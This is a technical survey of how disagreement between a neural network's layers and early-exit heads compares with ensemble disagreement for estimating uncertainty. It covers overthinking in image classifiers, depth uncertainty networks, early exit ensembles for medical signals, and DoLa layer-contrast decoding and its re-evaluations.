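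The network misclassified 41 percent of the test images. In about two in five of these errors, or 16 percent of all test images, at least one earlier head had predicted the correct class. Kaya and colleagues call this the destructive effect of "overthinking". They suggest that early heads recognize the prominent object, while later layers pick up irrelevant details. In one picture of a banana, the first head relied on the fruit's overall shape, but the final classifier relied on its exposed top and labeled the image "ice cream".

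If someone could always pick the right head, accuracy would rise from 59 to 75 percent. The 75 percent figure is generous because the network gets seven attempts at each image. The best confidence threshold raised accuracy only from 58.6 to 60.4 percent. The correct answers that later layers overturned had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct early answers, so they rarely triggered an exit.

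Early exits helped much more against a deliberate attack. In this test, an attacker had trained the network to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. The fourth head was right on 87 percent of such images, the sixth on 38 percent and the final classifier on 12 percent. Early exits with a confidence threshold of 0.8 raised accuracy to 84 percent. The attack made the final answer systematically wrong while the earlier layers still contained the right one, but ordinary errors need not follow this pattern.

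### The confusion score

To turn such disagreement into a warning, Kaya and colleagues defined a confusion score:

confusion = Σᵢ ‖p_final − pᵢ‖₁

Here pᵢ is the prediction of head i. The L1 distance, ‖ ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the Canberra example, the distances of the first four layers from the last are 1.0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, which gives a score of 3.0. The researchers then subtracted the average score on the training images and divided by the standard deviation.

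For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, normalized confusion averaged −0.29 on correct predictions and 0.71 on wrong ones. Final-layer confidence averaged 0.93 and 0.71, respectively. Compared with the average correct prediction, only 5.5 percent of the errors had lower confusion, but 24 percent had higher confidence.

This is good evidence that the score passes the first test on this network, but weaker evidence that confusion is better than confidence, because a cut-off at the average can flag different shares of the correct predictions for the two scores. If it flagged 45 percent of them by confusion and 25 percent by confidence, confusion would catch more errors partly because it raised more false alarms. AUROC would avoid this problem. Kaya and colleagues also didn't test whether confusion helps among images with the same confidence, which the second test requires.

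The experiment compared the score only with final-layer confidence. It didn't include a deep ensemble, so it can't show whether disagreement among the heads identifies the same errors as disagreement among separately trained networks.

Like variance across layers, the score can indicate confusion when the layers are growing more confident. It is 1.4 for the earlier example of three layers that become steadily more confident in the right answer, and 1.3 for the same predictions in reverse order. Kushibar and colleagues' results on medical images show that such a score can be lower when predictions are less reliable, so the success on VGG-16 may not carry over to other networks.

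### Prediction depth and difficulty

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* most directly links the layers of one network to disagreement among several networks. It measures prediction depth without exit heads. At each layer, the researchers find the 30 training images whose internal representations are closest to the new image's, and take their most common class as the layer's answer.

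One study of 25 image classifiers compared the prediction depth in one network, meaning the layer at which its answer settled, with how many of the other 24 gave the majority's answer. Fewer of them did so when the first network settled later. Answers that settled early were also more often correct.

This supports the claim that layer disagreement can indicate ensemble disagreement, but it has two limits. Counting top answers exaggerates small differences. Two networks that assign probabilities of 51/49 and 49/51 to the same two answers give different top answers, although their mutual information is almost zero. Depth is also correlated with the gap between the two highest output scores (−0.70 in one architecture). The comparison doesn't hold this gap fixed, so depth may add little information beyond final-layer confidence.

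The researchers also compared an image's depth when the network had not seen it in training with its depth when it was one of the training images. The extremes give four kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Depth if unseen | Depth if in training data | Prediction when unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | Nearly always right |
| Looks like another class | Low | High | Nearly always wrong |
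| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Likely to be wrong |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Often depends on the random seed |

An image classifier can mistake a bird against a blue sky for an airplane. When its layers settle on "airplane" early and other networks give the same answer, neither layer disagreement nor ensemble disagreement signals the error.

High prediction depth doesn't clearly indicate epistemic uncertainty either. The last row includes both unclear photographs and images from rare subgroups. More training examples could help with a rare kind of bird but not with a photograph that doesn't show enough detail. Prediction depth measures how much processing an input needs, so it may be high for both kinds of image.

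Another experiment shows the effect of randomness more directly. The researchers gave 40 percent of the training images random labels. Intermediate layers still tended to assign these images to their original classes, while later layers reproduced the random labels that the network had memorized. The layers disagreed because of noise in the labels. This counts against prediction depth on the fourth test, although that test concerns new questions rather than memorized ones.

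For the 100 images that best fitted the third row of the table, using layer 4's answer raised accuracy from 25 to 98 percent. But the researchers needed the correct labels to find these images, so a system couldn't find similar ones among new inputs in the same way.

### Prediction sets that account for earlier exits

An exit head can give a prediction set instead of a single answer. This is a list of answers that should include the correct one with, say, 95 percent probability. Jazbec, Forré and colleagues (2023), in *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets*, point out that earlier methods construct these sets separately at each exit, so an answer that one exit rules out may return at the next.

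Keeping only the answers that have been in every set so far prevents this, but then a miss at any exit removes the correct answer for good. With five exits and 95 percent coverage at each, the correct answer would have a 77 percent chance of remaining after all five if the misses were independent. In general, the chance could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent, depending on how much the misses overlap.

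Jazbec and colleagues instead carry evidence from one exit to the next. They use a range of plausible weights for each exit head and compute, for every possible answer y,

Rₜ(y) = ∏ₗ₌₁ᵗ p̄ₗ(y) / pₗ(y | Wₗ)

where p̄ₗ(y) is the probability of y averaged over the plausible weights of head l, and pₗ(y | Wₗ) is its probability under one random draw of those weights. The symbol ∏ means that the ratios of all exits up to t are multiplied together. The method removes y once the product exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for a 95 percent guarantee, and never restores it.

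In an ideal version, the random draws come from weights updated with the correct answer to the new question. The product for that answer then starts at 1 and stays at 1 on average. Under Ville's inequality, a quantity that behaves this way and can't be negative has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The guarantee therefore holds for all exits together, so engineers can stop at any of them without weakening it.

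Nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so the practical version uses weights that reflect only the training data. The chance of losing the correct answer by exit t is then at most

α + √(1 − exp(−Σₗ KLₗ))

where KLₗ measures how much the new example would change the plausible weights of head l. Even if these changes add up to only 0.01, the bound rises from 5 to 15 percent. The probability also refers to random draws of the heads' weights, with the rest of the network fixed. It doesn't describe how differently another training run might have turned out.

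On image classification, the sets were perfectly nested and still usually contained the correct answer, but they were up to about twice as large as those of the other methods.

Jazbec and colleagues also checked unfamiliar inputs, which few studies of early exit do. On artificial data with one input variable, the prediction intervals far from the training data quickly became empty, which the researchers treat as a sign of maximum uncertainty. But in a region closer to the training data with few examples, the intervals were narrower than where data were plentiful, wrongly indicating greater certainty. The variance due to uncertainty about each head's own weights, which doesn't involve comparing exits, did rise there.

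## Networks trained so that their exits form an ensemble

Engineers usually add exit heads to save computation, and disagreement between the heads is a by-product. Some researchers instead train a network so that its exits can act as ensemble members. Layer disagreement should have the best chance of replacing ensemble disagreement in these networks. Almost all of them classify images or medical signals, or make predictions from small tables of numbers, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

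### A probability for each depth

Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, treat the right depth of a network as an unknown quantity. Their Depth Uncertainty Network applies one output block to the state after each layer, which gives a prediction for every depth d. Each depth has a prior probability β(d), which was the same for all depths in the experiments. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

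p(d | D) ∝ β(d) · ∏ₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, d)

The product runs over the training examples D, so a depth gets a high posterior probability if it predicts the training labels well. The prediction for a new input x is the weighted average

p(y | x, D) = Σ_d p(d | D) · p(y | x, d)

A Bayesian average over depths can be computed exactly, whereas one over all possible weights has to be approximated. The average over depths has only one term per depth, and a single forward pass computes all of them.

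In the Canberra example, suppose the posterior gives layers 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and gives the first two layers zero. The weighted average probability of Canberra is 0.70, compared with 0.50 when all five layers count equally. Disagreement, measured as JSD with the same weights, falls from 0.13 to 0.07 bits. The posterior therefore removes some of the disagreement that arises only because the early layers are uninformed.

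The output block can also apply more computation than a logit lens. In the image classifiers, it contained three residual blocks as well as the final output step, so an early state still went through substantial processing before the prediction.

### Why direct training settles on one depth

The most obvious way to train such a network is to choose the weights θ that make the training labels most probable, averaged over depths. The gradient of this objective is

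∇ log p(D; θ) = Σ_d p(d | D; θ) · ∇ log p(D | d; θ)

Each depth's training signal is multiplied by its current posterior probability. Suppose there are two depths and 1,000 training examples, and the natural log of the probability given to the correct label is 0.005 higher per example at the first depth than at the second. The total lead is 5, which makes the first depth e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable. The second depth's gradient then gets only 0.7 percent of the total weight, so the first depth improves faster and its lead grows.

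In Antorán and colleagues' experiments on small tables of data, direct training put all the probability on a single depth. That depth varied with the random starting weights but was most often zero, meaning the network used none of its hidden layers.

Their remedy is variational training, which introduces a separate set of depth probabilities q(d) and maximizes

Σ_d q(d) · log p(D | d; θ) − KL(q ‖ β)

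For fixed weights, this expression is highest when q equals the true posterior. But q changes more slowly than the weights during training. If q starts at 50/50 in the example, each depth gets half of the training signal, and both can become good predictors before q shifts towards either one.

The researchers also trained an image classifier on pictures of clothing, using the variational method for 90 passes through the data and then the direct objective for 10 more. The depth probabilities hardly changed after the switch. The direct objective therefore also has solutions that use several depths, but direct training tends not to reach them.

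Variational training doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Bayesian GNNs for Molecular Property Prediction*, Lamb and Paige (2020) applied a version of it to a network that predicts properties of molecules using one to five rounds of message passing, in which parts of the molecule exchange information. The posterior put all its probability on five rounds, which left no disagreement between depths to measure. Lamb and Paige suspect that training missed the true posterior, but accuracy kept rising when they tried up to eight rounds, so five may have been the best option available.

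### What the depth posterior leaves out

The posterior covers the possible depths of one trained network, whose weights are fixed, so it can't represent the other networks that would have fitted the same data.

The depth probabilities are also the same for every input. Suppose depth 10 predicts better than depth 8 by an average of 0.01 in log-probability per training example. The posterior then favours depth 10 by a factor of 2.7 after 100 examples and about 22,000 after 1,000, when depth 8 has almost no effect on predictions. Disagreement between the two depths therefore all but disappears, even on topics that the additional 900 examples didn't cover. This is a problem for the fourth test, which checks whether disagreement falls with *relevant* training data.

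Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that one might expect the posterior to concentrate on one depth when the dataset is large. They argue that modern networks have enough spare capacity for several depths to fit the data about equally well. If they are right, the disagreement depends partly on how training divided the computation between layers, not only on the uncertainty that remains given the data.

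For numerical predictions, these networks divide the variance into disagreement between depths and noise in the outcome. The noise term is a single number learned for the whole dataset, so it can't show that outcomes are noisier for some inputs than for others.

### Comparisons with deep ensembles and dropout

On artificial data with one input variable and three separate clusters of points, the Depth Uncertainty Network, much like a deep ensemble, fitted the points well and became less certain between and beyond the clusters. Monte Carlo dropout was about as certain between the clusters as inside them. The Depth Uncertainty Network had 15 hidden layers, while the other networks had three each. A five-layer version of it showed noticeably less uncertainty between the clusters.

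Both methods failed on one task with two input variables, where neither became much less certain in the gaps between clusters. The paper on TULIP, a method that estimates uncertainty from a network's intermediate features, shows a similar failure with data arranged in spirals. Ensembles can be certain there even far from any training point, so a substitute that copied an ensemble perfectly would have the same weakness.

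The depths disagreed mostly far from the training data, whereas ensemble members also gave somewhat different predictions close to it. Averaging the ensemble members improved accuracy, but averaging the depths gave about the same accuracy on familiar inputs as a single network. Antorán and colleagues suggest that the depths agree near the data in networks without residual connections because, once one layer fits a training point, training does not push the next layer to change the prediction there. With residual connections, the depths differed somewhat more on familiar inputs. This pattern is promising for the third test, which concerns unfamiliar inputs, but less so for finding errors on familiar ones.

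A larger experiment used two million flights to train networks to predict delays and the next 100,000 to test them. The average log-likelihood (higher is better) was −4.95 for the depth network, dropout and a five-member ensemble, and −4.97 for an ordinary network. A measure of calibration for extreme outcomes (lower is better) was 0.087 for the depth network, 0.090 for the ensemble and 0.084 for the ordinary network. These differences are within the variation between training runs, so the depth network showed no clear calibration advantage over the ordinary network.

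Other tests left a gap in the training data and evaluated predictions inside it. Across nine small datasets, the depth network ranked behind the ensemble on log-likelihood. On ship propulsion data, the average log-likelihood was −16.3 for the depth network, −4.6 for the ensemble and −524 for dropout, although results varied greatly with the position of the gap.

The image experiments are the most informative because they separate the effects of depth and shared weights. Antorán and colleagues compared four kinds of predictor on artificially damaged CIFAR-10 photographs: an ordinary network, a depth network with 13 possible depths, a standard five-member ensemble, and "depth ensembles", whose separately trained members have different depths. The depth network was the most robust single-network method, but the standard ensemble was clearly better. Depth ensembles were better still, even with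 five relatively shallow members. Differences in depth therefore add useful variety, but the benefit was smaller when the members shared weights, as in the depth network.

On the most heavily damaged images, the depth network's log-likelihood matched that of about 1.8 separate networks. This figure compares the quality of predictions, not the effective number of votes, which depends on how errors correlate. The depth network had about 12 percent more weights than an ordinary network and took 2 percent longer per run. It made predictions ten times as fast as five separate networks, although that figure includes the time to load each network into memory.

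Another test mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers and had each method reject the inputs with the highest estimated uncertainty. The ensemble did best. The depth network could not separate familiar images that were hard to classify from unfamiliar ones. Replacing q with the exact posterior computed from the training data raised the depth network to second place, statistically close to the ensemble. The uncertainty estimate was therefore sensitive to how much weight each depth received, even in a network designed for this purpose.

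### Active learning and the fourth test

In active learning, a model helps choose which examples people label next. *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) selects examples mainly by the mutual information between depth and prediction, which is the weighted disagreement from the Canberra example. If the exits disagree because the model lacks training data, labels for the selected examples should be especially useful.

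The study used five artificial datasets, nine small tables of real data and the MNIST digits. On 10 of these 15 datasets, the depth networks did better than Bayesian alternatives such as dropout, each of which selected examples by its own disagreement. As the number of labels grew, the posterior shifted from shallow depths to deeper ones.

These results are consistent with the fourth test but not conclusive. The depth networks overfitted less than dropout on the datasets where they did better, so they may have learned more from their examples without choosing better ones. A direct test would train the same network once on examples with high disagreement and once on random examples. The shift in the posterior shows that the preferred depth depends on the amount of data, but it doesn't show that disagreement about a topic falls as the network learns more about it.

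The second study, *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, examined the bias that arises when choosing difficult examples makes the training set unrepresentative of the full range of cases. Giving each example a corrective weight can remove this bias. In earlier work by others, the correction helped simple models but not neural networks, possibly because overfitting offset the bias. Murray and colleagues expected depth networks to benefit because these networks overfit less than dropout networks.

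On nine datasets, the correction made almost no difference to prediction quality. The researchers suggest that the weights removed bias but added variance. The paper is inconsistent about whether overfitting or selection bias was larger in the depth networks, which makes the result harder to interpret. It also doesn't measure how disagreement changes with relevant data, so it adds little to the fourth test.

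### Early exit ensembles for medical data

A simpler design gives each exit its own head and averages the heads' outputs with equal weight. Qendro, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Early Exit Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested it with three network architectures on three medical imaging datasets. They report better calibration than Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, and say some uncertainty measures improved by up to a factor of two. Accuracy was up to 2 percent higher than that of a single network.

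Training minimizes the sum of the heads' losses, so the early layers also learn from errors at later exits. The average weights every head equally, so a weak early head can harm it. Qendro (2022), in *Efficient, robust and uncertainty aware mobile health*, therefore lets earlier heads have more capacity. In a network with ten blocks and 512 features in the last block, a typical setting gives the head after block 2 about 1,060 features and the head after block 8 about 610.

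Qendro also compares early exits to a family of models that estimate the same quantity, with accuracy and computation increasing from one model to the next. The larger early heads reduce the differences in accuracy, but the exits still aren't interchangeable.

*Robust and Efficient Uncertainty Aware Biosignal Classification via Early Exit Ensembles* (Campbell, Qendro and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed comparison. It uses heart recordings (ECG) to detect heart attacks, and brain recordings (EEG) to detect seizures and interference from eye movements. Every ensemble has five members. The first three columns of numbers show the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, so lower is better. The last two show the computing resources used by the eye-movement network.

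| Method | Heart attacks | Seizures | Eye movements | Weights (millions) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.059 | 0.432 | 0.589 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.362 | 0.574 | 23.8 | 52.5 |
| Separate networks of different depths | 0.036 | 0.318 | 0.438 | 30.1 | 31.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.045 | 0.316 | 0.400 | 119.0 | 62.9 |
| Exits of one network | 0.024 | 0.306 | 0.385 | 25.8 | 11.5 |

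The exits had the best score on all three tasks and took about a fifth of the deep ensemble's time. But on seizures, their lead of 0.010 over the deep ensemble is less than the standard deviation of either score across three random splits of the test data. The advantage on eye movements is more convincing, at 0.015 with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.004.

The study also measured diversity as the KL divergence between each member's prediction and the average prediction. The mean of this divergence over the members is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). On the eye-movement task, the median was about 0.024 both for the exits and for separate networks of different depths, so sharing weights had no visible effect on the typical amount of disagreement. The causes of disagreement may still differ, since an early exit can disagree just because it has less information.

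These scores measure the quality of the averaged prediction, so they don't show that disagreement identifies errors. Temperature scaling, which improved calibration in the BERT experiments without an ensemble, would have been a useful comparison. *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (2024) also warns that networks with several exits often estimate their uncertainty poorly, which makes it hard to tell easy inputs from difficult ones.

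*High Frequency EEG Artifact Detection with Uncertainty via Early Exit Paradigm* (Qendro, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the first test by reporting uncertainty separately for right and wrong predictions. Its network marks the parts of an EEG recording that contain interference, such as chewing or eye movements. The dataset covers 213 patients. The network has four early exits and a final output, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of the averaged prediction.

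| Method | Entropy, right predictions | Entropy, wrong predictions | Time relative to one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.243 | 0.457 | 5.2 |
| Five exits | 0.278 | 0.531 | 1.1 |

The paper emphasizes that the exits were less certain than dropout about wrong predictions. But they were also less certain about right ones, and with either method, wrong predictions had on average about 1.9 times the entropy of right ones. The exits therefore offer a similar contrast with much less computation, but these averages don't show that the exits detect errors better. The study did not compare the exits with a deep ensemble.

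Two examples from Qendro and colleagues show different kinds of disagreement. In one recording, the first and last exits placed an eye movement at different times, and they suggest sending such cases to a clinician. In another, the exits agreed on most of a muscle movement but not on exactly when it began and ended. This second kind may reflect an unclear boundary that more training data would not resolve. A single disagreement score would combine the two kinds.

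Qendro reports that the entropy of early exit ensembles on unfamiliar medical data was up to 77 percent higher than that of competing methods. This is encouraging for the third test only if entropy on familiar data doesn't rise by a similar proportion, which is what happened in the EEG comparison with dropout.

### Layer agreement in image segmentation

Layer Ensembles, a method by Kushibar and colleagues for outlining objects in medical images, worked best when scored by the area under a layer-agreement curve. The curve plots the overlap between outlines from neighbouring heads, in order of depth. The outlines of a clearly visible breast mass agree from an early layer. If the mass is faint, the early outlines overlap less and the area is smaller.

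The researchers used this area to select images for manual correction, and defined a poor outline as one with an overlap score below 0.90 against the expert's. Layer agreement was slightly more efficient for finding poor outlines than variance across a deep ensemble. The researchers left out the first three of the ten heads for breast masses and the first five for heart scans because that gave the best correlation with outline quality. If they made this choice on the test images, it would favour their method.

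The heads' averaged outlines were about as accurate as those of a deep ensemble. On breast masses, the overlap was 0.872 for the heads, 0.870 for the ensemble and 0.865 for a single network. The heads' probabilities were much better, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.306 against 0.615 for the ensemble. On heart scans, the ensemble had the lower negative log-likelihood, at 0.157 against 0.173 for the heads, although including more of the early heads lowered their figure to 0.140.

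The paper doesn't explain why variance across these heads was higher for good outlines, so its table may contain a sign error. Such an error wouldn't affect the result for layer agreement, since that correlation has the expected sign.

When Kushibar and colleagues added noise or other distortions to half or all of the test images, prediction depth shifted towards later layers. This is some evidence for the third test, but distorted images are also harder to outline. The experiment doesn't compare familiar and unfamiliar images on which the final layer was equally confident.

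Oleksiienko and Iosifidis use the name Layer Ensembles for a different method. Their network has several alternative sets of weights for each layer, and each sample uses one set per layer. Three alternatives in each of four layers give 3⁴ = 81 possible networks. These networks all predict from the last layer, so their disagreement reflects differences in weights, not depth. Two randomly chosen networks share the same weights in 1.3 of the four layers on average, so the 81 networks vary much less than 81 separately trained ones would.

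### How much members can share

The table lists the main designs by how much of the network their members share, from most to least. It also gives the approximate computation each design needs for one answer, relative to a single network.

| Design | What members share | Cost | Evidence on diversity and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Uncertainty Network | Layers and output block | 1.02 | Depths disagree mostly far from the data; quality of 1.8 separate networks on damaged images |
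| Exits with their own heads | Layers | 1.1 | Median disagreement equal to that of separate networks of different depths; better scores than a deep ensemble on three medical tasks |
| Branches after a common trunk | Early layers | Between 1 and the number of branches | A third fewer differing answers than two separate networks |
| Deep ensemble of five | Training data and architecture | 5 | Best results on damaged and unfamiliar images among standard methods |

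Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) designed *QUTE* for devices with only kilobytes of memory, too little even for an ordinary early exit ensemble. They attach several extra output blocks to the end of the network and train them to reproduce what the early exits have learned. All members of the ensemble therefore take the same final state as input. This saves memory, but if the network has discarded a relevant detail by the last layer, none of the members can recover it.

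Hydra Ensembles (2026) are closer to current language models because they use transformers. Their members come from pruning different attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. Two members can therefore process the same input differently from the first layer onward, whereas two exits differ only in where they stop. Members pruned from the same trained model can still inherit the same mistaken rule.

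The evidence doesn't show a single level of weight sharing at which exits lose their independence. In the classifiers from *Network Fission Ensembles for Low-Cost Self-Ensembles*, sharing early layers reduced disagreement, but two exits with partly separate weights disagreed as often as separate networks. Antorán and colleagues found that sharing clearly made results worse on damaged photographs, while Campbell and colleagues found no such harm on medical signals. One possible reason is that joint training improves the early exits, and on small datasets this outweighs the loss of independence.

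Engineers can also keep the ensemble members as separate networks that share nothing, and run fewer of them. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) uses a cascade, in which a second network runs only if the first one's uncertainty score is close to the decision threshold. Suppose a system abstains when confidence is below 0.70, and runs the second network only when the first one's confidence is between 0.60 and 0.80. If a fifth of the questions fall in that window, the system runs an average of 1.2 networks per question instead of 2. The paper shows that ensembles used this way can be more efficient than a single larger model, although engineers still have to train and store every member.

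In a cascade, disagreement means the same thing as in an ordinary ensemble, but only for questions that reach a second network. If the first network is confidently wrong, its answer falls outside the window and no other network processes the question. In Xia and Bouganis's earlier experiments, disagreement was the best uncertainty score only for images of this kind.

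## Layer-contrast decoding: disagreement as a source of knowledge

Decoding is the step in which a language model uses its probabilities to choose a token. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Layer-contrast decoding subtracts an early layer's prediction from the final layer's, on the theory that the later layers add knowledge. This differs from an ensemble, which averages predictions that disagree.

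### How DoLa works

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, choose each token in four steps:

1. They read a prediction from several early layers with the logit lens.
2. They select the early layer whose prediction has the largest JSD to the final layer's.
3. They discard every token that has less than a tenth of the top token's probability at the final layer.
4. They score each remaining token y by the formula below and apply softmax to the scores.

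score(y) = log p_final(y) − log p_early(y)

The candidates in the first step are the even-numbered layers within one range, such as the upper half of the network. The researchers choose this range using separate validation questions.

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is", and its final layer gives Sydney a slightly higher probability than the correct answer, Canberra. Layer 24 gives Sydney, Canberra and Perth probabilities of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, a distribution only 0.006 bits from the final layer's. Layer 16's distribution is further away, at 0.093 bits, so DoLa selects it.

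| Token | Layer 16 | Final layer | Final ÷ layer 16 | After the contrast | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.675 |
| Canberra | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3.0 | 0.83 | 0.300 |
| Perth | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.0 | excluded | 0.025 |

The score is the logarithm of the ratio in the fourth column, so softmax rescales the remaining ratios to add up to one. DoLa chooses Canberra because its probability tripled between the two layers while Sydney's fell. Perth's probability grew by a larger factor, but the third step removed it because 0.04 is less than a tenth of 0.51. Without that step, DoLa would have chosen Perth.

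An ensemble would average the two predictions and become more confident in Sydney. Swapping the two predictors leaves that average unchanged but reverses the sign of DoLa's scores. DoLa therefore treats the final layer as the expert and the early layer as the amateur. It adapts contrastive decoding, an older method that subtracts a small language model's predictions from those of a large one.

The third step also prevents DoLa from correcting errors that the model makes with very high confidence. When the final layer gives its top token more than about 91 percent of the probability, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so DoLa picks the same token as greedy decoding.

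### The premise that later layers add facts

Chuang and colleagues illustrate their premise with the capital of Washington State. The wrong answer, Seattle, has a high probability at every layer, but the correct one, Olympia, gains probability only in the higher layers.

They also measured where predictions change in LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. When the model named Wole Soyinka as the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, in 1986, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the earlier layers' predictions and the final layer's stayed high until the last few layers for the name and the year. For words such as "was" and "the", it was small from the middle layers onward. In a collection of 3,250 texts with labelled names, the layer whose prediction differed most from the final layer's was one of layers 20 to 30 for 59 percent of name tokens and 22 percent of other tokens.

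This shows that the model's predictions settle later for names than for common words. It doesn't show that the late changes reflect factual knowledge, since names are also harder to predict. The result also counts against treating the same JSD as a measure of uncertainty, because the answer about Soyinka was correct even though its most informative words had the highest disagreement.

If the premise fails for a question, the contrast can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. This would happen in the table's example if Canberra and Sydney changed places. Moving away from the earlier prediction would also worsen the "overthinking" errors that Kaya and colleagues found, in which later layers overturn a correct earlier answer.

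### DoLa's original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models. Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category, first with greedy decoding and then with DoLa.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
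| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points. On the 33B model, however, the share of truthful answers fell. The test counts "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative, and DoLa made this model much less likely to give that response. Part of the improvement therefore came from answering more often rather than from more knowledge.

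The best range of layers depended on the task. The upper layers worked best on TruthfulQA, and the lower layers worked best on GSM8K and on FACTOR, which asks for the accurate continuation of a passage from four options. The choice of layer within the range also mattered. On FACTOR's news passages, LLaMA-13B scored 61.1 percent without a contrast, 62.5 percent with DoLa and 53.8 percent when the layers to contrast were chosen at random.

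On GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, DoLa cut accuracy on the news passages from 41.0 to 22.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the layers of small models don't differ enough in the knowledge they encode.

### Re-tests on other models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models from seven families. They found little or no improvement on TruthfulQA except with the first LLaMA and Pythia.

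Da Silva and colleagues also found a flaw in how Chuang and colleagues scored TruthfulQA. This kind of multiple-choice test adds up the scores of each answer's tokens. The usual scores are log-probabilities, which are never positive, so extra tokens can never raise the total. Chuang and colleagues had left out the final softmax because the results were better without it. Da Silva and colleagues report that the scores were then all positive, which favours long answers. For example, eight tokens scoring 1.5 each beat four tokens scoring 2 each. On TruthfulQA, the longest answer is often the correct one.

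To measure this effect, the researchers removed the layer contrast, shifted the final layer's scores so that none was negative, and then added a constant to them. The table shows the percentage of the total score that went to correct answers. For DoLa, the researchers used the settings that gave each model the most correct top answers.

| Model | No contrast | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Constant added, no contrast |
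|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

Favouring long answers reproduces almost all of the original gain without using any early layer. With correct scoring, DoLa still helped the first two models, had almost no effect on the next three and harmed the last. The scoring flaw affects only the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so it doesn't explain the gains on open-ended answers.

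Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) reported broader gains in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. In their tests, DoLa raised the same measure on Mistral-7B from 48.0 to 56.3 percent. But they followed the original evaluation protocol, so the length bias may account for some of the improvement.

Their main proposal is to choose the early layer by its attention instead of its JSD. One version selects the layer that concentrates its attention on the fewest earlier tokens. This raised the measure from DoLa's 56.5 percent to 62.8 percent on LLaMA-7B but made no difference on Mistral-7B. The best range of layers again varied. For DoLa on TruthfulQA, it was the upper half of LLaMA-7B and the lower half of Mistral-7B, although both have 32 layers.

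Results in other settings are also mixed. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found that DoLa was inconsistent on models that answer questions about sound, and sometimes did worse than greedy decoding. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 versions of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and none gave a meaningful net gain. On Mistral-7B, for example, subtracting half of layer 30's normalized scores corrected 7 of the errors but made 23 correct answers wrong. This is a severe limitation because confident errors are where a check on the model's answer would help most.

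### Why the early prediction often adds little

Using the logit lens, Da Silva and colleagues also found that the correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions both had low probabilities in the early layers, and that both probabilities began to rise at the same layer. In the Seattle and Olympia example, by contrast, the wrong answer leads from the start. If an early layer gives both answers a probability of 0.00001, dividing their final-layer probabilities by that number leaves their order unchanged.

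*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the early prediction selected by DoLa contained little information when tested on 1,000 trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Its average entropy was 11.75 nats, almost equal to the 11.76 nats of a uniform prediction over the model's 128,256 tokens. The final prediction's average entropy was 1.37 nats. On average, the top 25 tokens of the two predictions had only 0.43 tokens in common.

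DoLa's selection rule helps explain this. When the final layer is fairly confident, an earlier layer's almost uniform prediction has a large JSD from the final layer's, so the rule tends to select layers whose predictions contain almost no information about the answer. Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa chose layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, the shallowest allowed, in over 80 percent of cases on TruthfulQA. A layer can therefore have a large JSD simply because the logit lens doesn't work there.

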